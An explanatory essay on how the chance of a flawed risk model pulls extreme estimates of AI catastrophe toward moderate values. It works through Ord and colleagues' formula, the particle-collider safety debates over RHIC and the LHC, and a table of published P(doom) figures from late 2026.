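# Why model uncertainty pulls extreme AI catastrophe estimates toward moderate values

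## How the chance of a wrong model moves a probability

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone gives that artificial intelligence will kill most of humanity or permanently take control away from it. People in the field call this number their P(doom), though they define it differently and use different time horizons. Published figures run from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. Each figure comes from a risk model, which is the set of assumptions and reasoning its holder used to derive it. Some risk models are spreadsheets of probabilities, and many are arguments that nobody has fully written down. Any of these models may be wrong, and that possibility matters most for estimates very close to zero or one.

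AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and its own practitioners say the field has not yet settled on its basic concepts. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, asks how anyone working in such a field can be very confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, or very confident that it won't. The relevant arithmetic is older than the AI debate and applies to any forecast that rests on an argument.

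The standard illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), an election model gives a candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and the reader knows nothing else about the race. The reader should still be less sure than that, because a programmer may have made a mistake, the polls may share a bias, or the statistician may have left out something that decides elections. Each of these is far more likely than one in a billion, so the sensible level of confidence depends almost entirely on how often election models go wrong. Alexander therefore distinguishes the confidence inside an argument from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.

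Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, discussed forecasts of the 2016 US presidential race in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. He recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident had given her 95% or 98%. One lost election cannot prove a 95% forecast wrong, since such forecasts should fail one time in twenty, but it shows the kind of event that the remaining few percent have to cover.

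### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote the relation down while examining safety reports for particle colliders. Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs and A the event that the argument in the report is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

This is a standard identity of probability theory. A risk report supplies only one of its terms, P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument holds. The report cannot fully account for the chance that its argument is wrong, because that would take a further argument about the first, which could also be wrong. Readers who want P(X) have to estimate the other terms themselves.

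Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

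A shorter notation helps when the same sum comes up again and again. Write p for the model's own estimate, the probability of catastrophe if the risk model is sound. Write ε (epsilon) for the chance of model error, which is P(not A), and q for the fallback probability, the probability of catastrophe if the risk model is unsound. The all-things-considered estimate, the one a person holds after allowing for the chance that their own model is wrong, is then

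(1 − ε)p + εq.

This is a weighted average of p and q. It differs from p by ε(q − p), so the correction moves the estimate a fraction ε of the way from p to q. People who say that doubt should move every forecast toward 50% are implicitly assuming that the fallback probability q is 50%.

### Floor and ceiling

The model's own estimate, p, cannot be less than zero, so the first term cannot be negative and the total has a floor of εq. Because p also cannot exceed one, the first term is at most 1 − ε and the total has a ceiling of 1 − ε + εq, or 1 − ε(1 − q). These limits hold for every risk model, including one in which catastrophe is impossible. In that case p is zero and the total is still εq.

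The table takes a chance of model error of 10% and three fallback probabilities.

| Model's own estimate (p) | Corrected, q = 1% | Corrected, q = 10% | Corrected, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 94.9% |

In the middle column, an estimate of 0.01% rises to about 1.0%, which is a hundredfold increase, or about one percentage point. People on different sides of the AI debate tend to pick the description that suits them. The hundredfold increase matters for deciding how much money to spend on prevention, because the expected loss grows by the same factor, even though catastrophe is still unlikely.

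At the other end, 99.9% falls to 90.9%, a drop of nine points. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 9.1%, about ninety times what it was, so in proportional terms the correction is nearly as large as the one at the low end. An estimate of 10% does not change, because it already equals q.

Ord and colleagues note that moderate estimates barely move, with 10% becoming 10.001% in their example. This is true for the very small error terms they had in mind. With a 10% chance of model error and a fallback probability of 50%, a 10% estimate rises to 14%, which is a small but not negligible change.

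Their paper concerns tiny risks, but its argument is not a general case for more worry. They accept the objection that, for an arbitrary estimate, extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability as raise it. When an estimate is extremely low, nearly any fallback probability will be higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the total up. When an estimate is extremely high, they say, the situation is symmetric and doubt brings the total down. They focus on upward corrections only because their subject is tiny risks. Anyone who uses the formula against a forecast of 0.01% must therefore also accept its use against one of 99.9%.

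### What a published figure commits its holder to

If someone publishes a probability as an all-things-considered estimate, with every doubt already included, the formula also limits what they can consistently believe about ε and q, because the estimate must lie between the floor and the ceiling.

A published estimate of 0.01% requires εq to be at most 0.01%. An estimate of 95% requires ε(1 − q) to be at most 5%, and an estimate of 99.9% requires it to be at most 0.1%. The next table shows the limit that each estimate places on the fallback probability q for different values of ε, the chance that the model is wrong.

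| Chance of model error (ε) | To publish 0.01% | To publish 95% | To publish 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | q at most 10% | any q | any q |
| 1% | q at most 1% | any q | q at least 90% |
| 5% | q at most 0.2% | any q | q at least 98% |
| 10% | q at most 0.1% | q at least 50% | q at least 99% |

Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance that their whole case for catastrophe is mistaken can consistently give a 95% estimate, however likely they think catastrophe would be if the case failed. If they put the chance of error at one in ten, a 95% estimate requires them to think catastrophe is at least 50% likely even if the case fails. If they think it is only 10% likely in that event, their estimate can be at most 91%. Many pessimists do think the danger is great on almost any view of AI, so 95% is consistent with their beliefs.

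An estimate of 99.9% leaves much less room for error in the model. Someone who gives that estimate and admits a 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong must also believe that catastrophe is still 99% likely if it is wrong. If they instead think catastrophe would be only 10% likely in that case, they must believe the chance of an error in their risk model is about one in 900.

The low figure is harder still to justify, partly because it is the more extreme of the two (0.01% is as extreme as 99.99%). To publish 0.01% while admitting a one-in-ten chance of error, an optimist has to believe that catastrophe would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance if the optimistic case turned out to be wrong. That may be defensible, since there could be separate reasons to think that new technologies hardly ever threaten a whole species. But the estimate would then depend almost entirely on those reasons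 rather than on the original risk model.

These limits are the most generous possible because they assume the model itself contributes nothing. An optimist whose own model gives 0.005% has already used about half of the allowance.

### What counts as model error, and how common it is

The bounds matter only if ε is not negligible, and another kind of uncertainty is easily mistaken for it. Risk engineers have standard terms for the different kinds, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in its guidance for reactor risk studies. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about input values, such as the failure rate of a pump. Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to represent some part of the plant and none is clearly more correct than the others. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the analysis leaves out, whether or not the analysts know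 of them. Engineers usually treat parameter uncertainty by replacing each single value with a probability distribution and carrying the spread through to the result. They seldom treat the other kinds so formally. According to the NRC, the typical response to model uncertainty is to choose one approach and then check how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying six probabilities, one for each step on the way to it. Doubt about whether the fourth step deserves 40% or 70% is parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether catastrophe has to pass through those six steps at all is model uncertainty, in the broad sense that includes missing pathways. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates handles parameter uncertainty with some care and reaches a best estimate of about 1.6%, but warns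 that the result holds only under quite specific structural assumptions. Putting wide ranges on the inputs does not change the chance that the structure is wrong, though it can make the whole calculation look more cautious than it is.

Ord and colleagues find the engineers' pair of model and parameter too crude for their purpose, because it has no place for a slip in the arithmetic or for a failure of the background theory. They split soundness into the adequacy of the theory (T), the adequacy of the model built from it (M) and the correctness of the calculation (C):

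P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Small doubts add up quickly. A forecaster who is 95% confident in the theory, 90% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculations can be only about 85% confident that all three are right, so ε is about 15%.

Their historical cases show that an error bar gives little protection against a wrong model. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly twice the top of their range. Their model had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, to the reaction. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. His range didn't account for the heat supplied by radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

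"Adequate" is weaker than "correct". Newton's mechanics is incorrect but adequate for most engineering. A risk model counts as sound if it gets the relevant features right to the precision the question needs. The definition of model error therefore affects both ε and q. If a critic counts every small flaw as an error, ε will be large, but q should be close to p because most of those flaws would barely change the answer. If the critic counts only fatal errors, ε will be smaller and q can be further from p. It would be a mistake to combine the large ε from the first definition with the distant q from the second.

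Ord and colleagues collect indirect evidence on how large ε is for published science. Journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, and a statistical analysis suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the rate of serious error. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals involved a wrong dose, even though staff have strong reasons to get these simple calculations right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

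None of this comes from arguments about the future of a technology, where the theory is less developed and no experiment can correct it. Tetlock's 2005 study is closer to that case. It covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in politics, economics and journalism. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

These two numbers fit the formula fairly well. If "little or no chance" means a p of roughly zero, the share of such events that occurred is the floor, εq. The share of sure things that failed is ε(1 − q). Adding the two shares gives an ε of 42%, with a q of about 36%. This calculation is rough because the experts did not mean exactly zero, and the two groups of predictions may have had different error rates. It would be rash to apply the 42% to AI, because political pundits in 2005 had no record on that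 subject. Still, the experts' extreme judgments failed in both directions, and somewhat more often when they called an event a sure thing.

Other arguments deserve far more trust. Ord and colleagues concede that lotteries could not run unless someone could calculate probabilities below one in a million correctly. A person with a calculator can sort a thousand odd numbers into primes and composites and expect to make almost no mistakes. So ε depends on the particular argument, and no single rate of human error applies to every case. A forecaster can also lower ε by finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion, because the fallback probability then applies only if both arguments fail. If each has a 10% chance of error, the chance that both fail is 1%, and with a q of 10% the floor drops from 1% to 0.1%. Independence is hard to achieve in the AI debate, since people who share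 a conclusion have often read the same few books.

### Counting the doubt once

The correction applies to a model's own estimate. If someone has already adjusted that estimate for the chance that the model is wrong, a critic who adjusts it again counts the same doubt twice. With ε and q both at 10%, one correction lowers the pessimist's 99.9% to 90.9%, a second lowers it to 82.8%, and ten lower it to about 41%. After enough corrections, any estimate approaches q, and the risk model's original estimate has almost no effect on the result.

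*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how much weight to give other people's judgment, recommends keeping two numbers separate. Someone may have a credence of 0.8 "by my lights" and an actual credence of 0.6 after accounting for their peers' views. The essay suggests that the first number is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice. The essay is about correcting for peers' views, but the numbers before and after a correction for flaws in a model can be kept separate in the same way.

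A few AI forecasters do publish both. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will reach certain capabilities but not the probability of catastrophe, gives its model's output next to each author's all-things-considered view. One author, Eli Lifland, moved his median date from late 2030 to the middle of 2032, mainly because of possible shortages of training data and what he called unknown model limitations and mistakes. He had also adjusted the output of the group's previous model, keeping to 2030 for one milestone when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He adjusts less this time because the new model has had more testing, which amounts to choosing a smaller ε. For catastrophe itself, *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes a similar step in its author's first attempt, which turned an inside view of around 37.5%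 into an all-things-considered 3.38% to allow for biases and for factors the model had not captured well.

Most published figures are not labelled as either a model's own estimate or an all-things-considered probability. A number given in an interview may be the output of an argument or a gut feeling that already includes the speaker's doubts, and the speaker may not know which. If the figure is a model's own estimate, the formula can be used to correct it. If it is all-things-considered, it should be left alone, and the formula can be used to check whether its holder can accept the bounds on ε and q that it implies.

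The correcting argument could also be mistaken. Allowing for that isn't double counting, because the doubt concerns a different argument. Ord and colleagues apply this doubt to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The report's estimate of one in a billion, which their method had raised to one in a million, then becomes about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original figure.

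### Why the fallback probability is the hardest term

We have so far assumed a value for q, and the pull toward moderate figures depends on that value lying between the extremes. If q is tiny, so is the floor. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* complains that people on all sides of the AI debate see a disaster with a precedent and infer at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude worse. The complaint is fair as arithmetic, because the formula has no built-in minimum of 1%. With a 10% chance of model error, a 1% floor requires a q of 10%, and that value has to be argued for. Model uncertainty can also make an estimate more extreme. If a forecaster at 90% thinks every rival account of AI is more frightening than their own, their q is above 90%, and admitting doubt would raise their estimate.

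Ord and colleagues call this probability the most difficult component of their equation to estimate. The evidence about the risk has already gone into the risk model, so to set q, a person has to imagine that the model is unsound, without being told how, and then say how likely a catastrophe would be. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. The other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, not the chance that the man is innocent. The probability that the accused is guilty must be somewhat above 80%, since he might have done it even if the witness is unreliable, but the testimony gives no way to work out how far above.

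Lohn prefers to report a range rather than choose a value for q. The range runs from Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, to Plausibility, which is 100% minus the evidence against it. In his example, an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. Belief in catastrophe is 0.3 × 20%, or 6%. Belief in safety is 0.3 × 80%, or 24%, so the Plausibility of catastrophe is 76%. The 6% and 76% are the values of (1 − ε)p + εq when p is 20%, ε is 70%, and q is zero or one, respectively.

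With an ε of 10%, the same procedure turns an estimate of 0.01% into a range from about 0.01% to 10%, and an estimate of 99.9% into a range from about 90% to 99.9%. Model uncertainty alone therefore only widens an extreme estimate into a range that extends toward the middle. Choosing a single figure within that range requires a value for q.

If one picks q by treating all the unknown possibilities evenly, the result depends on how many of them one imagines. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) starts from a model in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds. If each has an even chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. The list may be incomplete, so he adds a catch-all for safeguards that nobody has thought of, again at even odds, which halves the probability to 3.125%. But if the catch-all contains four separate safeguards,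 the same rule gives 0.39%, an eighth as much. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning the catch-all a number or even a range. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* similarly distinguishes a P(doom) of 15% from an engineer's probability that a bridge will collapse. Bridges have fallen before, including some that engineers had declared safe, so an engineer can at least look up what tends to happen when the calculation is wrong.

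Grossi's conclusion weakens the formula less than it might seem to. Being unable to estimate q is a serious problem for anyone who wants a corrected estimate to the nearest percent. It is a worse problem for anyone who defends an extreme estimate, because they need grounds for believing that q lies in a narrow range. Ord and colleagues argue this way about colliders, asking what would justify a very low value of q without offering a value themselves.

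Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticizes the "nontrivial probability gambit," in which someone assigns a small but respectable probability to a strong and implausible claim, offers no significant new evidence for it, and relies on the enormous stakes to complete the argument. A critic who picks a q of 10% because it sounds modest is open to this charge, and the middle columns of the first table are no reason to believe that the risk from AI is at least 1%. The charge applies equally to an unargued q of 0.1%, which someone needs to defend a published estimate of 0.01% while admitting a one in ten chance of being wrong.

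## Particle collider safety reports: where the argument was first worked out

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which accelerates gold nuclei to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek seems to have started a new scare while trying to calm them. He wrote in *Scientific American* that RHIC could not credibly produce a black hole, then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might produce strangelets, lumps of an unfamiliar form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but the press soon began asking about it.

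Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* covers three mechanisms. A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallows the matter around it. It might shift empty space into a state of lower energy, starting a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Or it might make a strangelet, a clump containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter, which could convert every nucleus it touches into more strange matter.

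The usual answer is the cosmic ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed the Moon long ago. The argument relies on little theory about exotic matter, because these collisions have already happened a vast number of times.

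### Two in a billion

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, whatever it creates flies off at almost the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up against other nuclei. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge nearly at rest and survive. The Moon's long history might therefore be no evidence that RHIC is safe.

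Dar and colleagues found natural head-on collisions in deep space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet with nearly equal and opposite momentum. Magnetic fields would trap any slow strangelets these collisions made, and the strangelets would end up in the gas that forms new stars. A strangelet inside a star would convert it, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that someone would have noticed if strangelets were raising that rate by half. They calculated from this that a single gold collision has less than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the annual risk was below two in a billion.

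They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this does not follow, because an annual risk of two in a billion adds up to one expected disaster over 500 million years. He also stressed that their figure is an upper bound and that the true risk may well be zero.

Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the calculation. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the calculated risk. Even if only one step had that one in 10,000 chance, the chance of a mistake would be 50,000 times the calculated risk.

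This does not put the risk itself at 0.3%, since most mistakes would barely change the bound. If the true supernova rate were ten times the assumed one, for example, the bound would rise only to two in a hundred million. A mistake matters if it means we can't infer what would happen in New York from what happens in space. Dar and colleagues describe one such case, in which strangelets stop growing at about the mass of the Earth and so could consume a planet without visibly affecting the stars. They thought this absurdly contrived and put the odds at around one in 10⁴⁹, but that number comes from a theory of strange matter that they describe as incomplete.

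The Brookhaven reviewers made a plainer mistake when the first version of their report described weak limits on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They had used the Moon's survival to set several upper limits, some on more cautious assumptions than others, and Kent pointed out that the weakest allowed a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth over RHIC's ten-year life. The reviewers removed the phrase, although they still considered the theoretical case against strangelets sufficient by itself. Kent mistakenly doubled one of the reviewers' limits when copying it into his own paper, and corrected it only twelve years later, in 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked about the figure.

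### A flaw found after five years

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a problem with any argument from survival. Observers can only find that their own planet has survived. Even if catastrophes sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would look back on an unbroken history. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the safety case used too narrow a model, because it ignored the fact that only survivors can collect the evidence.

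The argument was fairly easy to repair for black holes and strangelets. The other planets and many very old stars have survived too, and people on Earth could have lived to see most of them destroyed. Vacuum decay was harder because its bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than Earth, which formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that a planet suffers less than about one such natural catastrophe per billion years. Since the Brookhaven review suggested that nature triggers the feared events at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, this limit put the annual accelerator risk below one in a trillion.

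That is about 2,000 times lower than the bound from Dar and colleagues. Experts had missed a flaw in a safety argument for years, and the repaired argument was more reassuring than the original. Part of the improvement came from new evidence rather than the repair.

The repair is also disputed. Kent's reply to Tegmark and Bostrom, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, calls their inference a fundamental error. A black hole or strangelet that arrived before the solar system existed would probably not have stopped the Earth from forming, so frequent catastrophes of that kind would not favor early planets. His objection is weakest against vacuum decay, the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would ruin a region of space whether or not it had planets yet. Kent adds that on cautious assumptions the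 Brookhaven review supports a factor of ten rather than a thousand. Even with Tegmark and Bostrom's billion-year figure, that would weaken the limit to one in ten billion. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that survival does not bias the historical record in this way. If so, there may have been no flaw to repair. It is hard to say how many errors this small literature contains, but none of them is a reason to think RHIC was dangerous.

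The argument that colliders were safe from black holes changed more than once. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then being built at CERN, the European laboratory, might make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned new work. Johnson criticizes CERN but does not conclude from this record that the LHC is dangerous.

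The model behind the Castle Bravo bomb test, by contrast, underestimated the danger. The bomb's designers understood the nuclear physics and knew the stakes, but they had left out a source of energy, and fallout from the larger explosion hit a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The direction of an error depends on what the model omits. Someone who knows only that a model may be wrong doesn't know what it omits, so they can rely only on the fallback probability.

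### How often such arguments fail

Ord and colleagues had no large sample of failed collider reports, so they borrowed error rates from medical journals and hospitals. They also cite audits of working spreadsheets, which found error rates of around 88%. People who analyze catastrophic risks probably check their arithmetic better than busy hospital staff do, but Ord and colleagues still think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

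These numbers show that careful people make mistakes far more often than once in a million attempts, but not how often a mistake reverses a conclusion. A rounding or copying error, for instance, would barely change a limit of one in a trillion. Johnson applies an error rate of one in ten or one in a hundred to the LHC's safety assessment and treats it as a rough upper bound on the total risk. That bound is correct, but the actual risk would be that high only if every flaw in the assessment meant certain disaster.

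Retraction rates also come from papers that received ordinary scrutiny. When Schneier (2009) posted the abstract of Ord's paper on his security blog, in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, one reader objected that physicists had checked the LHC safety papers much more thoroughly. The objection has some force, but scrutiny has limits even at CERN. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and nobody caught the mistake in four engineering reviews.

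Motives affect the error rate too. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. John Ellis, who worked on one of its reports, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the cosmic ray argument always settled the matter. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer, whether protesters or advocates, tend to build models that produce it.

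Their division of an argument into theory, model and calculation helps because different checks catch different failures. A second team that repeats a calculation can find a slip, but it will miss a false theory that it also accepts. The LHC assessment relied on relativity, the theory of quarks, Hawking's theory of black holes, and assumptions about how to combine them. Before the LHC's launch, Ord argued in the Uehiro Centre blog post *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* that theory was the weak point. Physicists already knew that relativity and quantum mechanics were inconsistent, and the LHC would be working with tiny, dense, fast-moving objects, where the two conflict.

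### Three arguments for one conclusion

Giddings and Mangano supplied CERN's new safety case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They first argue, without relying on Hawking's original derivation, that a TeV-scale black hole should evaporate. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law forbids the decay of a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

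Giddings and Mangano then suppose that the black holes are stable instead of evaporating. Most would begin with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have been making the same black holes for billions of years. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would have stopped the lighter ones and the Sun the rest, yet both bodies have survived. Black holes from a collider would therefore be dangerous only if they lost their charge but did not evaporate. They know of no consistent theory in which this happens, because similar quantum principles govern both processes.

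Most of Giddings and Mangano's paper assumes that the LHC makes stable black holes anyway. A neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay and grow. Its growth would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions alter gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. If it is larger, growth could be faster, but then black holes from cosmic rays would also have lodged in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and destroyed those stars long ago. Astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old. This evidence rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometers, so both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometers. Where a value was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the more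 dangerous one.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument matters only if the ones before it have failed. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But Kent had warned in the RHIC debate that limits drawn from observation also rest on theory, so one theoretical error could damage both kinds of argument. If the failure of the evaporation argument raised the other two chances to 10% each, the chance that all three fail would be one in 10,000. However, an error about the quantum physics of black holes might mean that they can neither evaporate nor lose their charge, in which case the survival of the Earth and the Sun would rule out the danger.

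Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, a certain white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving. This number assumes the physics of cosmic rays and dense stars is right, and no human argument is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰. CERN preferred to avoid probabilities in public. Its chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero, which is at best the probability if every safety argument is correct.

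### The bound for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to find the remaining risk acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed about 6.5 billion people, leaving aside future generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They granted the safety report an ε of 10⁻⁴, meaning that only one in 10,000 arguments of similar apparent quality contains a serious error. To keep the product of ε and q under the limit, the fallback probability q must then be below 0.15%.

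They called it overly bold to put q that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the report should not be the last word on safety. They also said the numbers were illustrative. An ε of one in a million would allow any q up to 15%. A correction in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* gives Ord's own estimate of the total risk as between one in 10,000 and one in a million. If ε is one in a thousand, that estimate implies a q between 0.1% and 10%.

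There is a fair case for a lower q, because a strangelet disaster requires several things to be true. Stable strange matter must exist, some of it must carry a negative charge, a collider must produce a piece of it, and that piece must survive being slowed down and keep growing. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that strangelets with a positive charge or a short life would be harmless. A flaw in a safety report would usually leave most of these conditions as unlikely as before. But physicists judge them unlikely partly on the basis of theories that the report also uses, so a failure of theory could undermine several of those judgments at once, although an arithmetical mistake would not affect them.

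### Would the argument forbid everything?

Mangano heard Ord present the argument at Oxford in 2008 and objected that he could apply a one in a thousand chance of error "to everything". Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that could threaten human survival. When Reason's reporter asked him for another example, he could not think of one.

A reader of Schneier's blog made the objection with a parody. He imagined a "pencilet", which turns all matter into pencils when someone drops a pencil fast enough. If physicists have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about pencilets, and pencilets have a 10% chance of being real in that case, then dropping a pencil has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the world.

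Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has described a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. This explains why people may go on dropping pencils, but not why the parody's probability is wrong. The mistake is the 10%, because no theory predicts pencilets and many separate facts count against them, so q would be minuscule even if one argument failed. Strangelets and microscopic black holes, by contrast, came out of published physics. Johnson makes a similar point about physicists who joked that quantum mechanics also gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons. The LHC's critics had a specific mechanism in mind and thought nobody had ruled it out, so they were not relying on the fact that anything is possible.

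Some improbable theories that predict catastrophe with high probability fall between pencilets and established physics. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, discusses these and finds no simple method for dealing with them. The idea that losses cancel also applies beyond pencils. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that abandoning the LHC could lead to extinction if humanity later needed the physics. Kent accepts that a small chance of a great benefit belongs in the calculation, but he rejects the fear that strict limits would stop all progress, because further theory and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC.

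The argument also applies to itself, and the strength of Ord and colleagues' reply depends on how much one doubts the method. At 90% doubt, much of the correction remains, but someone who gave the method a one in a thousand chance of being right would raise a report's estimate from one in a billion to only about two in a billion. The reply also works for high estimates. If a correction lowers an estimate from 99.9% to 90.9%, someone with 90% doubt about the correction should end up at about 99.0%, which still makes survival ten times as likely as the original estimate did.

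### What changes for AI

Collider physicists could reduce ε with well-tested theories and a natural record of similar events, but AI forecasters have neither. No established theory predicts how a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would behave, and there is no natural record of such systems to study. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally cover disasters that become possible only after someone develops a technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms, so it would not generally cover a catastrophe caused by superintelligence either.

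Forecasters therefore cannot justify an ε of 10⁻⁴ for AI, whichever conclusion they draw. Optimists have no evidence of safety comparable to the survival of old white dwarfs, and pessimists have no record of other civilizations that built such systems and died. Researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, which nobody could do with strangelets, but both camps have to extrapolate from those experiments to systems that do not exist yet. An error in that extrapolation could invalidate a forecast of safety as easily as a forecast of doom.

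## Where published estimates of AI catastrophe stand in late 2026

AI researchers and forecasters have published probabilities of AI catastrophe across nearly the whole range from zero to one. Two entries in the table below come from Forecasting Research Institute projects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts, and the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) polls AI models. The table ranks estimates from lowest to highest, and it ranks groups that gave estimates for several dates by their 2100 figure.

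| Estimate | Whose | When given | What counts as catastrophe | Horizon | Assumes superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Yann LeCun | Undated, while he worked at Meta | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | Not stated |
| About 3% | Metaculus users | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | No |
| 0.3%, 2%, 5% | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly kills more than 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | No |
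| 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | 1,321 AI researchers | Fall 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | No |
| 10% (median) | 241 language models | November 2026 | Same as for the researchers | None | No |
| Above 10% | Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | No |
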